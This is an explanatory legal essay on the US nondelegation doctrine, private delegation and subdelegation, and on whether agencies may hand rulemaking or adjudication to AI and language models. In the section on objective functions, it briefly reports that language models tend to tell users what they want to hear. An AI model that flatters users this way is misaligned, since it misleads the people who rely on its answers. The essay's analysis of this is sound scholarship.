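# The nondelegation doctrine and constitutional limits on delegating government decisions to AI

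## What the nondelegation doctrine forbids, from 1928 to today

In United States constitutional law, the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from transferring its legislative power to another body. It rests on the opening words of Article I, which vest "all legislative Powers herein granted" in Congress. Most disputes concern statutes that leave decisions to the President or a federal agency. Legal scholars now ask whether the doctrine, or the related limits on giving public power to private parties, restricts agencies' use of artificial intelligence to draft rules or decide cases. The answer depends on what the doctrine forbids, which has been very little for most of its history.

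A federal agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), has only the powers that a statute gives it. It uses them in two main ways. In rulemaking, it issues general rules that bind the public, such as a limit on a pollutant. In adjudication, it decides an individual case, such as a benefit claim or a licence application. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out how agencies do both and how courts review the results. Before adopting most binding rules, an agency must publish a proposal and take public comments. Congress can amend the APA or exempt an agency from it, because the APA is an ordinary statute, but it cannot amend or waive the nondelegation doctrine, which binds Congress itself.

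A binding rule looks a good deal like a law, a difficulty the Supreme Court recognised early. In 1825 Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Congress may not delegate powers that are "strictly and exclusively legislative", but may leave others to "fill up the details" of a statute. Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, an annotated history of the case law, traces a second justification to 1813, when the Court let Congress make a trade restriction depend on the President's finding that France had stopped interfering with neutral shipping. Under both theories, Congress made the law and someone else carried it out.

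### The tariff case of 1928

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), a dispute over an import duty. The Tariff Act of 1922 set the duty on barium dioxide, a chemical, at four cents a pound. Another section of the Act, the one at issue in the case, directed the President to raise or lower duties to equalise production costs at home and in competing foreign countries. The President proclaimed an increase, and the customs collector in New York charged the importer six cents a pound.

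The statute left the President little room. It listed criteria for comparing costs, required the Tariff Commission to investigate before any change, and limited the change to 50% of the statutory rate, according to Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The duty Congress wanted was roughly the American cost per pound minus the foreign cost, with a minimum of two cents and a maximum of six. A cost gap of five cents would give a duty of five cents, and a gap of eight would give six. Measuring production costs in two countries takes judgment, but the President did not have to decide what the tariff was for.

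Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote for a unanimous Court that Congress does not give away legislative power if it lays down an "intelligible principle" that the delegate must follow. Gorsuch argues that the principle was intelligible in 1928 because of a fixed rate, numerical bounds and a required finding of fact, and that the phrase has since taken on another meaning. The 2025 majority replies that Taft's reasoning did not depend on a number. The majority's reading of the opinion is better, since Taft stated the test in general terms. But the Court only had to approve a bounded formula in that case.

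### What was missing in 1935

The Court has struck down only two delegations to the executive, both in 1935. Both were in the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal statute meant to revive the economy during the Depression.

*Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* concerned "hot oil", which is oil that producers pumped in excess of state quotas. The Act let the President ban its shipment across state lines. This was a narrow power over one product, but Congress stated no policy on when he should use it, set no standard and required no finding of fact, so he would have complied with the Act whether or not he banned the shipments.

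*A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* concerned a much larger power. The President could approve "codes of fair competition" drawn up by industry groups, or prescribe his own, for any trade in the country. Congress had at least stated some aims here, such as eliminating unfair practices, making full use of productive capacity and rehabilitating industry, but the President could justify almost any code as serving one of them. The Act also lacked the administrative procedures that had accompanied other broad delegations, so a court would have had little to check a code against.

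Why did no other statute follow these two? According to Justia, the Court has distinguished them again and again, sometimes by finding a standard in the newer statute, sometimes by pointing to the vast reach of the 1933 Act, and sometimes by relying on required findings and procedures that the Act lacked. (The Court also struck down a coal statute in 1936, but there the delegates were private coal producers, a matter for separate law.)

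### How lenient the test became

The cases after 1935 show how little guidance a statute needs to give. In 1943 the Court upheld the power of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to license broadcasters as the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" requires. The FCC had used that power to regulate contracts between networks and stations in order to curb monopoly, a policy the statute did not mention. The Court has also accepted "just and reasonable" rates, "fair and equitable" prices and air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". It reads such phrases in light of the statute's purpose and surrounding provisions, which is why it keeps upholding standards that seem empty in isolation.

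In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Court went further and openly accepted that the delegate would make policy. Congress had created the Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, to write binding sentencing guidelines for federal judges. The commission had to decide how serious crimes were relative to one another and how much an offender's characteristics should count. The Court listed the standards in the statute, admitted that they left significant discretion, and upheld the arrangement. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented on other grounds but gave the best-known explanation of the Court's leniency. He reasoned that no statute can be entirely precise, so the argument is always over how much discretion is too much, and judges are poorly placed to decide that.

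The Court has been strict on one point, which is that the guidance must come from Congress. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it held that an agency cannot rescue an invalid delegation by adopting a narrow reading of its own powers. The test therefore concerns the statute and has little to do with how carefully, or by what method, an agency later makes its decisions.

### *Gundy* and the stricter alternative

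*Gundy v. United States* (2019) seemed to put the test in danger. The Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act of 2006 requires sex offenders to register in every state where they live, work or study. It authorized the Attorney General to "specify the applicability" of these requirements to people convicted before the Act. Herman Gundy pleaded guilty to a sex offense in Maryland in 2005, left prison in 2012, moved to New York and never registered. After he was convicted of failing to register, he argued that Congress had let the Attorney General decide whether the law covered people with earlier convictions at all.

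Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four Justices (opinion reproduced by FindLaw), answered by reading the statute narrowly. She read it as requiring the Attorney General to apply the Act to people convicted before it passed as soon as feasible, with discretion only over the practical problems of the transition. She relied on an earlier decision about the same section, on the stated purpose of a "comprehensive" national system, and on the definition of a sex offender as someone who "was convicted". She also reasoned that Congress had been worried about more than 100,000 offenders missing from state registers, so it would have been odd to let one official excuse them all. She conceded that the unlimited power Gundy described would have raised a nondelegation question.

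Only eight Justices took part, because Justice Brett Kavanaugh had joined the Court after the argument. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Samuel Alito avoided a four-to-four tie by casting the fifth vote for the result, but denied Kagan a majority by not joining her opinion. Alito was willing to reconsider the approach of the past 84 years if a majority would do so, according to the American Constitution Society (2019).

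Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, and proposed to go back to what the dissent took to be the older rules. These would allow Congress to enlist others in three situations:

- Congress has made the policy decision and leaves someone else to fill up the details. A nineteenth-century statute, for instance, required makers of oleomargarine to mark and stamp their packages, and left the design of the marks to a tax official.
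- Congress has written the rule but makes its effect depend on a fact that the executive must find. The 1922 tariff fits here, since the duty moved only on a finding about production costs.
- The task is not legislative to begin with, or overlaps with powers the Constitution gives to another branch. Foreign affairs is the main example.

Gorsuch thought the registration law fitted none of them. As The Daily Signal summarised the dissent, the Attorney General could impose all, some or none of the requirements on all, some or none of the earlier offenders, and could change course at will. That goes well beyond filling in details, and no finding of fact triggered or limited the power.

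The two sides disagreed about both the test and what the statute meant, and much of the difference in their conclusions came from the second disagreement. If Kagan's reading is right, the delegation looks modest even by the dissent's standards.

### The Court keeps the test

Alito's vote and the three dissents led many to expect the Court to revive the doctrine, but it did not. In June 2025 the Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research* by six votes to three. The case concerned the fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications carriers pay for the fund. Each quarter the FCC divides the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' projected revenue, and each carrier pays that fraction of its own projected revenue. The statute sets no rate or cap, but it requires contributions to be "sufficient" to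 support the programmes.

Kagan, now writing for a majority, held that this was enough. "Sufficient" sets a ceiling as well as a floor: nobody who asked a friend to order sufficient food for five people would expect 500 boxes of pizza. The statute also identifies the beneficiaries and confines the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and already in wide use. The majority applied the test in two parts, asking whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. It refused to require a number in tax statutes, because a law allowing the FCC to collect anything up to $5 trillion would then pass while a tightly worded law without a figure would fail. (The Court also rejected a separate challenge to the private company that helps run the fund.)

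Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, argued in dissent that the scheme failed even the existing test. He wrote that taxation is among the gravest powers of government, so Congress must give more guidance when it delegates that power, and that the Court had never approved a domestic tax without a rate set by Congress, except for direct taxes on property. The dissent also accused the majority of rewriting the statute by turning factors that Congress had told the FCC to "consider", such as whether a service was essential or widely used, into conditions it had to meet. The dissent cited the fund's growth as evidence that it had no real ceiling. Spending rose from $2.29 billion in 1998 to $8.59 billion in 2024, nearly doubling after inflation. The majority started from 1999, when the new programmes were fully running, and found that charges rose from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion by 2024, in constant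 dollars. Most of this difference comes from the choice of baseline, and neither series is strong evidence of what the statute permits.

The objection to the majority's reading is serious. "Shall consider" is ordinarily weaker than "shall ensure", and the FCC had long said that a service need not meet every criterion. If the Court will read a loose statute more strictly to uphold it, very few delegations will fail. But the stricter reading now binds the agency, so a challenger who loses the constitutional argument may still have narrowed the agency's power.

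Roberts, who had joined Gorsuch in 2019, joined Kagan this time. So did Kavanaugh, whose concurrence explains that a Justice worried about agency power might still leave the test alone because other rules now partly address that worry. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, they also presume that Congress has not given an agency power over questions of vast economic and political significance unless the statute clearly says so. Because that doctrine is a rule for reading statutes, Congress can satisfy it by writing more clearly, but even a clear statute is invalid if the Constitution forbids the delegation.

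A *Harvard Law Review* comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) called the doctrine "remarkably lax". But the challengers had not asked the Court to replace the intelligible principle test, so Gorsuch did not press the stricter test from *Gundy*. The stricter test still lacked a majority, but the decision did not directly reject it.

The Court did not take it up in 2026 either. In February, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the President no authority to impose tariffs. That ruling interpreted the statute and left the intelligible principle test unchanged. Thomas, dissenting, argued that the nondelegation doctrine does not limit Congress's power to delegate authority over import duties at all, a possibility Gorsuch had left open in 2025. On June 22 the Court refused, without explanation, to hear a challenge to the EPA's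 method of allocating production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that trap heat. Clark (2026), in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*, quoted the challengers' lawyers, who called the current doctrine "broken, possibly beyond repair". The refusal did not decide the merits, but it left in place the lower court's ruling for the EPA.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided the same month, the Court struck down most of the limits that protected the independence of regulatory agencies, according to *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (Totenberg, 2026). This partly addresses a concern in Kavanaugh's 2025 concurrence that no elected official is accountable for how an independent agency uses its discretion.

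### Whether the test should be stricter

The best argument for a stricter test starts from the difficulty of passing a law. A bill needs majorities in two differently elected chambers and either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Neomi Rao, a federal appeals judge, regards that difficulty as a protection for liberty in her debate over the clause with the Yale law professor William Eskridge on the National Constitution Center's website (Eskridge and Rao, in *Article I, Section 1*). A broad delegation lets an agency avoid that difficulty. Rao doubts that Congress will guard its own power, since members can avoid blame for hard choices and then seek influence over the agency that makes them. Power is also hard to take back once Congress has given it away. Gorsuch adds that rules of interpretation don't help when Congress hands over its power in plain words.

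The historical support for this is mixed at best. Kavanaugh lists delegations from the first years of the republic, including military pensions under "such regulations" as the President might direct and patents for inventions that officials thought "sufficiently useful and important". Gorsuch answers that pensions, patents and embargoes were never strictly legislative matters. That may be right, but it makes the stricter test depend on classifying government functions, and people will dispute the classifications. Mistakes would have serious consequences. Kagan warned in *Gundy* that if the registration law was invalid, "most of Government is unconstitutional", and Eskridge fears that strict enforcement would unsettle decades of agency rules.

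The more basic problem is that the proposed test still depends on a question of degree. Judges would have to decide when a detail becomes a policy, and under the stricter test they would do so more often and with less guidance from past cases. Eskridge prefers to let Congress delegate and to enforce the limits it sets, though he complains that the Court has applied the major questions doctrine more readily against the Biden administration than against Trump's. That complaint weakens the case for his own approach, but it also weakens the case for the stricter test. If judges apply a rule of interpretation unevenly, there is little reason to expect better of a constitutional rule that is just as vague and that Congress could not correct.

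It is also unclear whether a stricter test would limit the delegations most open to abuse. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees that broad powers over emergencies and national security invite abuse, but rejects Gorsuch's remedy. Gorsuch's categories give Congress more room to delegate where the President has independent constitutional powers, as in foreign affairs. The statutes most at risk would be domestic ones that tell an agency to act in the "public interest" or to protect public health and let it decide what that requires. The 1922 tariff would survive under either test.

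## Delegation to private parties and to subordinates

The cases so far concerned Congress giving power to the President, an agency or a public commission. Courts and commentators often use "delegation" for two other transfers. When the government gives public power to a company or trade group, the private nondelegation doctrine limits what it may hand over. In subdelegation, an agency or official passes on statutory authority to its own staff or to someone outside. The limits on subdelegation come mainly from the statute, so Congress can lift them. An agency that let a contractor's AI system choose the content of a rule could face both objections, and answering one would not necessarily answer the other.

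### The coal cases

The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) states that the government may not confer unsupervised governmental authority on a private actor. The rule comes from two disputes over coal. A 1935 statute let the largest producers and the miners' representatives negotiate wages and hours that then bound the rest of the industry. A minimum wage took effect across a mining district once the producers of more than two-thirds of its coal had agreed on it with representatives of most of its miners. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down this arrangement, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form".

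Self-interest is one reason that giving this power to private producers would be worse than giving it to an agency. A large mine could agree to a wage that it could afford and its smaller rivals could not. The Court also pointed out that the producers held no public office. It presumed that officials were disinterested but did not presume this of private persons, so its objection would apply even to a private body with nothing to gain. The holding rested on due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee that the federal government will not take liberty or property without fair procedure. Due process protects the small producer, whereas the intelligible principle test protects Congress's place in the constitutional structure. The due process objection would seem to apply just as well to an official who had money at stake.

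Congress rewrote the scheme, and the Court upheld the new version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Regional boards of producers now proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, disapprove or modify them. The Court found this lawful because the boards "function subordinately" to the commission, which had "authority and surveillance" over their activities. The producers were as self-interested as before, but a government body now reviewed their proposals before the prices bound anyone. How much this protects people depends on how closely the commission reviews the proposals, and the Court set no standard for that review.

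### Who sets the Universal Service Fund charge

The question came back in 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The private company in that case was the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), a nonprofit that runs the telephone and internet subsidy fund for the FCC. Each quarter the work goes as follows:

1. USAC estimates the fund's expenses and submits projections of the carriers' revenue.
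2. The FCC reviews the projections and may revise them. Under its own rules, USAC's expense projections count as approved if the FCC takes no action within 14 days of publishing them.
3. The FCC uses these figures to set the carriers' charge.

The last step is close to simple division, so USAC's figures largely determine the charge unless the FCC changes them. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped those figures. The Court replied that such a scheme is lawful if the private body's recommendations cannot bind anyone without "an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

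This standard is low, because an agency that had the power to refuse recommendations but approved every one unread would still meet it. But the FCC had much more control over USAC than final approval. It appoints USAC's board and approves its budget. USAC must also follow the FCC's rules in all its tasks, and anyone aggrieved by its actions can ask the FCC to decide the matter anew, as the Department of Justice explains in its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) in a later case. USAC was also forecasting costs for a programme whose policy the FCC had already set. The Court did not have to decide whether the power to refuse would be enough if a private body made the policy and the agency had no other control over it.

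### When the agency reviews afterwards

The dispute over horseracing is harder because the private body can act first. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 relies on a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to propose and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Four of its nine board members come from the industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees the Authority. Congress modelled this arrangement on the securities industry, where private bodies propose rules under a federal commission.

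Under the original Act, the Authority's rules took effect only if the FTC approved them, but the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute and the FTC's own regulations. It could not reject a lawful rule because it preferred a different policy, and it had no general power to rewrite the rules. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this gave the FTC too little control. Congress responded by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, and the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have all accepted the amended rulemaking system. Requiring an agency's "say-so" may therefore give the agency little control if the statute obliges it to approve.

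The courts still disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, impose fines and sue in federal court to stop violations. Someone it punishes can appeal to an FTC administrative law judge, who considers the case afresh, and then to the FTC, which can take new evidence. The penalty takes effect at once unless the judge or the FTC suspends it during the review. On June 30, 2025, after its decision on USAC, the Supreme Court sent cases from all three circuits back for reconsideration, according to the racing publication TrueNicks' *Supreme Court Agrees to Review HISA; Other Steps Remain*.

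In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit again upheld the Act in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*. It reasoned that the FTC can review the Authority's sanctions, and could use its rulemaking power to restrict investigations or to require the Authority to get permission before bringing a case. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit disagreed. It called investigating, fining and suing "quintessentially executive functions", and found that the Act did not let the FTC overrule the Authority's decisions to investigate or charge. The court concluded that "tail-end" review did not cure this, partly because a trainer who faces a long and expensive case may settle before the FTC reviews it.

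Some of the disagreement arises because the challengers attacked the statute on its face, so they had to show that it could never operate validly. The Department of Justice needs only one valid use, and its example is the rule limiting how often a jockey may strike a horse with a riding crop. The Authority watches a video of the race and imposes a sanction, and then the FTC or its judge watches the same video and decides again. The Department argues that the Authority has, in practice, only made a recommendation.

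The example works well for a fine that the FTC suspends until it has seen the video, but less well for an investigation or a lawsuit, because later review of a sanction cannot restore the time and money already spent. *Consumers' Research* can support either side. It favours the Fifth Circuit because a penalty that takes effect before the FTC has acted does not meet the literal "say-so" rule. But the Court also counted the FCC's fresh review of USAC's actions as evidence that USAC was subordinate, and the FTC has the same kind of review. The Fifth Circuit has the better argument on investigations and lawsuits. On fines, the Sixth Circuit's decision to wait for an actual case seems sensible.

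Parties from both cases have petitioned the Supreme Court for review. In August 2026 the Department of Justice conceded that the circuits conflict on enforcement and urged the Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision while holding the Sixth Circuit case. According to the Congressional Research Service, the petitions were still pending on September 8.

### Passing authority down or out

Whether Congress allowed the agency to bring in someone else at all is a separate question, one of subdelegation. The leading case is *United States Telecom Association v. FCC*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 2004. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors, and told the FCC to decide which parts, considering whether competitors would be "impaired" without them. For the switches that served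 homes and small businesses, the FCC left much of that decision to state utility commissions, which would decide market by market. The court held that the FCC had no power to do this.

The court presumed that Congress permits an agency to delegate a task to a subordinate unless there is evidence to the contrary, because no agency head could personally decide every benefit claim. For delegation to an outsider, it presumed the opposite unless the agency could show that Congress had given permission. The court worried that the public would no longer know whom to hold responsible, and that an outsider might pursue its own goals without the agency's national perspective. The outsiders in this case were state commissions, which are public bodies, so the presumption depended on whether the decision-maker worked under the FCC, and a private firm would have fared no better.

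Under this rule, an agency may still make a state's or tribe's consent a reasonable condition of its own approval, and it may ask outsiders to gather facts or give advice. But it must make the decision itself. The court warned that an agency may not rubber-stamp an outsider's decision under the guise of taking advice, and that a vague claim of final authority does not make the arrangement lawful.

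That sounds stricter than the "say-so" rule, and it is. The two are compatible because *U.S. Telecom* concerned what Congress had authorised and *Consumers' Research* concerned what the Constitution permits. An agency that approves a contractor's work without reading it might satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine and still break the statute. Congress could remove the statutory obstacle by writing the permission into law. (*U.S. Telecom* is also the decision of one appeals court, though that court hears many of the challenges to federal rules.)

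The line between gathering facts and making decisions is not always clear, as *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* shows. The FCC limits how many radio stations one company may own in a local market, so the market's boundaries affect how many stations a company may own. In 2003 the FCC stopped defining markets by the reach of stations' signals and adopted the boundaries drawn by Arbitron, a private firm that measured radio audiences, where those existed. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the change in 2004.

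A boundary on Arbitron's map could decide whether a merger was legal, so the firm seemed to do more than supply facts. But the FCC had chosen the map and written the ownership limits, and Arbitron had drawn its markets for advertisers and broadcasters, without considering any particular merger. The bigger danger was that Arbitron might later redraw a market to please a client, changing the rule's effect without an FCC vote. To guard against this, the FCC made owners wait two years before they could benefit from a boundary change. This seems a better safeguard than a formal right to overrule Arbitron that the FCC would have had little reason to use.

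### Whether there is one private doctrine

The Constitution has no clause about private delegates. Alexander Volokh, a law professor who writes for The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, concludes that there is no single private nondelegation doctrine either. In an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, Volokh argues that courts have put several separate limits under one name:

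- Giver-based limits concern what a body may give away. The intelligible principle test is one, and it is the same whoever receives the power.
- Recipient-based limits concern who may hold a power. The Appointments Clause, which controls how federal officers get their posts, is the main example.
- Application-based limits concern unfairness to the person on whom someone uses the power, and come mostly from due process.

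On this view, some private delegations are invalid, but not merely because the recipient is private. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson expressed a similar doubt in a short concurrence in *Consumers' Research*.

*Carter Coal* fits the scheme because its holding was about due process. A long dispute over Amtrak, the passenger railway, fits too. Amtrak had helped to write performance standards that affected the freight railways whose tracks it used. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose, regardless of what its statute called it, because the political branches had created it, controlled its board and supervised its budget. In 2016 the appeals court in Washington held that the arrangement still violated due process, because Amtrak had a financial stake in regulating its competitors for track. The due process objection therefore did not depend on Amtrak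 being private.

The later cases fit Volokh's view less well. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court found an intelligible principle and then asked separately whether USAC was subordinate to the FCC. Perhaps it was only confirming that the FCC had kept the power, so that there was no private delegation to forbid. That reading is harder to apply to the Fifth Circuit, which in 2024 rejected the claim that financially interested people were unfairly regulating their competitors in horseracing, but still struck down the enforcement provisions for lack of supervision. The Supreme Court later vacated that ruling for reconsideration. Subdelegation doesn't fit neatly either, because the issue is what power the agency may give away, but the presumption about whether it may do so depends on who receives the power. Volokh may be right about the Constitution, but an agency that hires a private firm today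 still has to plan for courts to ask whether it supervises the firm.

The classification also affects the remedy. If the problem is weak supervision of the horseracing Authority, Congress can give the FTC more control, as it did for the rules. In a brief urging the Supreme Court to take the case, Volokh stressed instead that the Authority's members were not political appointees. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, likewise argues that the directors of a private body with government power must be appointed the same way as federal officers. To fix that defect, Congress would have to change how the directors are chosen, since more FTC review would leave their appointments unchanged.

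## Whether a machine can be a delegate

Every delegate so far has been a person or a body made up of people. In *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks* (The Regulatory Review, 2016), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, used the word "cyberdelegation" for government reliance on computer programs to make decisions. The word suggests that an agency gives power to a program much as Congress gives power to an agency.

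*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) makes the fullest argument that delegating government decisions to a machine raises no constitutional problem. It distinguishes supportive use, in which software informs an official's own judgment, from determinative use, in which the software's output settles the outcome. It treats supportive use as ordinary research help and concludes that even determinative use should survive a nondelegation challenge.

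In machine learning, a program improves at a task by going through data many times. A program that reads handwritten digits for the postal service, for example, adjusts its calculations to reduce the share of digits it gets wrong. Reducing that share is its objective function, the measurable goal its designers set. The designers cannot say exactly which features of a handwritten two the program relies on.

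Their main example of rulemaking was a simulation at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces. Programmers would write several possible rules and create simulated employers that try to maximise their profits. Machine learning would determine how those employers would respond to each rule. A simulated OSHA would then select the rule that best met a goal chosen by the real OSHA, which could adopt that rule automatically.

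### The objective function as a principle

Coglianese and Lehr first argue that an objective function is itself a kind of intelligible principle. They reason that if Congress may tell an agency to act in the "public interest", a goal precise enough for a computer must be clear enough too. They have in mind a statute that expressly authorises machine learning, and they assume that it would also give guidance about the goal. The argument would be strong if Congress wrote the goal into the statute, which would then resemble the 1922 tariff formula and might pass even Gorsuch's stricter test.

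They admit that Congress is more likely to grant authority in ordinary words, with the agency then deciding to use a machine. The agency would then write the objective function, which conflicts with the rule from *Whitman* that the guidance must come from Congress. In *Whitman*, an appeals court had found the EPA's reading of its power over air quality too open-ended and had sent the matter back for the agency to find a more definite criterion. The Supreme Court rejected that remedy because choosing the missing limit would itself be an exercise of legislative power.

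An objective function or prompt written by the EPA would be in the same position as that criterion. The agency does not need to add an intelligible principle to a statute that already contains one, and it cannot supply a missing one through mathematical precision. Coglianese and Lehr reach the right result for nearly every statute, but only because nearly every statute passes the test regardless of what the agency specifies.

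Precision also tends to hide the policy choice. Cuéllar gives the example of economic sanctions, where people readily agree that the aim is to change the target country's behaviour. A program would need a rule for how much of one goal to give up for another, and that rule would implicitly make the trade-off even if nobody had discussed it. The law lets agencies make such choices under broad statutes, but an official who accepts a technician's formula may make one without noticing.

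Language models fit the argument less well than the programs of 2017. The vendor sets the training goals of a commercial model, and the agency adds a prompt in ordinary language that can be as vague as any statute. A prompt asking for a rule "in the public interest" specifies far less than the scoring system in the OSHA simulation. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher 2026) points out that the same model may give different answers to the same question, and that models tend to tell users what they want to hear.

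### Self-interest and control

The second argument concerns the coal cases. Coglianese and Lehr argue that private lawmaking was so objectionable in *Carter Coal* because the producers were self-interested, whereas an algorithm has no self-interest and pursues whatever goal officials specify. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese later went further and suggested that algorithms might be "more faithful agents of democratic institutions". The argument has some merit, since a program that screens benefit claims has no career interests that could bias its decisions.

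But a disinterested delegate can still be unaccountable and arbitrary. Zoldan (2020), in *Delegation to Nonexperts*, gives the human example of a Michigan committee with the power to delay or block state environmental rules. Its voting members include two members of the public, a small business owner and representatives of various industries, and few of them know much about dams or drinking water. Zoldan thinks self-dealing should be rare because most members have little to gain from most of the rules they review. For the same reason, they have little incentive to learn the subject and lose little if they decide badly, so they may overlook an important problem or misread the evidence.

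The comparison with software is imperfect because a language model may know much more about water chemistry than the committee does. The point about accountability applies better, because software takes no oath and has no reputation or job to lose, so any accountability has to come from the people who use it.

The argument also depends on officials setting the goals, but when an agency rents a commercial model, a company has already trained it. The company probably has no stake in a rule about storing fish, but it has an obvious stake in one about electricity for data centres or government purchases of AI, where a due process objection like the one in *Carter Coal* would be much more plausible. Ascher leaves open whether tools controlled by powerful private companies should ever play a substantive role in federal policymaking.

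Coglianese and Lehr's third argument is that humans keep control. Officials design the system, and they can reject its output, change its settings or "pull the plug". In the OSHA simulation they have a lot of control, since people have written every rule that the program could select. Coglianese and Lehr thought this was unavoidable because software could not compose a rule's content from nothing, although it might fill in some factual passages.

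Language models have removed that limit. The Department of Transportation has reportedly planned to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules, according to Ascher. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. An official who uses such a model has not approved the options in advance, so control depends on what the official does with the draft. A signature might satisfy the "say-so" rule in *Consumers' Research*, but how carefully the official must read the draft before signing is a separate question.

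Control can also weaken over time. Cuéllar expects that programs which now assist an agency's experts may later replace them, and that the lost expertise would be expensive to rebuild. Officials could still switch the system off, but they might have nobody left to do its work.

Some systems act too fast for anyone to review each decision. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge this, but think the power to disable or modify the system afterwards will usually be enough. The Fifth Circuit has since made that less certain. In the horseracing litigation, it held that later review by the FTC did not make it constitutional for a private body to have the power to investigate and sue. Because the case concerned a private organisation, the ruling would apply most directly to a system that a vendor runs for an agency.

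### Measuring, applying and choosing

The last argument is that algorithms are measuring tools. Coglianese and Lehr rely on the FCC's use of Arbitron's radio markets, and compare machine learning to a thermometer that food regulators use "to determine the optimal temperature" for storing fish. But a thermometer shows only how cold the fish is, and someone must still decide the optimal temperature, given the risk of illness and the cost of refrigeration.

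A system measures when it only reports a fact, as a thermometer does. It applies a policy when officials have set the standard and the system works out what that standard requires in a particular case. It chooses when its output determines the standard.

Los Angeles uses machine learning to control its traffic signals. Coglianese and Lehr treat each light as a simple rule for the drivers who reach it, and note that no official can explain why a particular light is red at a particular moment. The system does more than measure, because drivers have to obey it. But the law already fixes what red and green mean, and if officials have set the goal for traffic flow, the system is applying their policy. That goal can still contain a choice that nobody discussed. A system built only to minimise delays for vehicles could leave pedestrians waiting. (The federal nondelegation doctrine does not govern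 a city's traffic lights, but a federal system could work in the same way.)

In a hypothetical example, a federal safety agency uses a system that forecasts the risk of a pipeline accident and automatically orders the pipeline to shut down when the risk is high. If officials decide how much risk triggers an order, the system applies their decision. This resembles the old statutes that took effect once the executive found a certain fact, such as one about foreign shipping, although an unexplained forecast is a weaker basis for government action than that kind of finding.

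The important choice is where to set the threshold, because a lower one prevents more accidents but cuts off more customers. If the system also sets the threshold, it makes that tradeoff. Even a threshold set by officials affects every case, as a general rule would, and Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* argues that some such design choices may need to go through formal rulemaking. That requirement would come from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Congress could waive it.

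Suppose OSHA asks a language model for a rule that will reduce ladder injuries at reasonable cost, and the model produces both a rule and a justification. The draft has to specify which employers are covered, what they must do and what happens if they don't. Coglianese and Lehr listed these matters as normative choices that machine learning could not make directly. If OSHA adopts the draft unchanged, the model has chosen the policy and supplied the reasons for it. If officials had already settled those matters and wanted only clearer wording, the model's work would be clerical.

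The intelligible principle test does not distinguish between these cases, because it concerns what Congress gave the agency. The difference between them matters for subdelegation, where a court asks whether the agency has handed off a decision the statute left to it.

### Subordinate, outsider or neither

Under *U.S. Telecom*, courts presume that an agency may delegate work to subordinates but not to outsiders. Coglianese and Lehr argue that delegating to machines is also permitted, because an agency head may rely on aides and instruments when the head must endorse the results or can override them. Ascher similarly compares language models to law clerks and junior lawyers, but offers the comparison as advice to managers about supervision and doesn't suggest that courts should enforce it.

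The comparison is useful for everyday work but doesn't settle the legal question. An agency can discipline a careless employee, but Ascher notes that models lack professional accountability. A commercial model also resembles an outsider in that its maker can change it without a decision by the agency, much as Arbitron could have redrawn a radio market. An agency could reduce this risk by using a fixed version and testing any replacement before adopting it.

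It seems better not to treat the machine as a delegate, because software cannot hold legal authority. A court should instead look for the person whose decision the output reflects. If an official set the pipeline threshold, the official made the decision and the system carried it out. If the vendor's engineers set it and nobody at the agency considered it, the agency has let an outsider decide. The case is harder when a language model makes a choice that neither the agency nor the vendor anticipated. An official who examines that choice and adopts it has made the decision, but if no one does, the agency has failed to exercise its own authority, however a court classifies the machine. Cuéllar warned that automation could spread responsibility between an agency's leaders and the designers of its software, making it harder to find out who decided.

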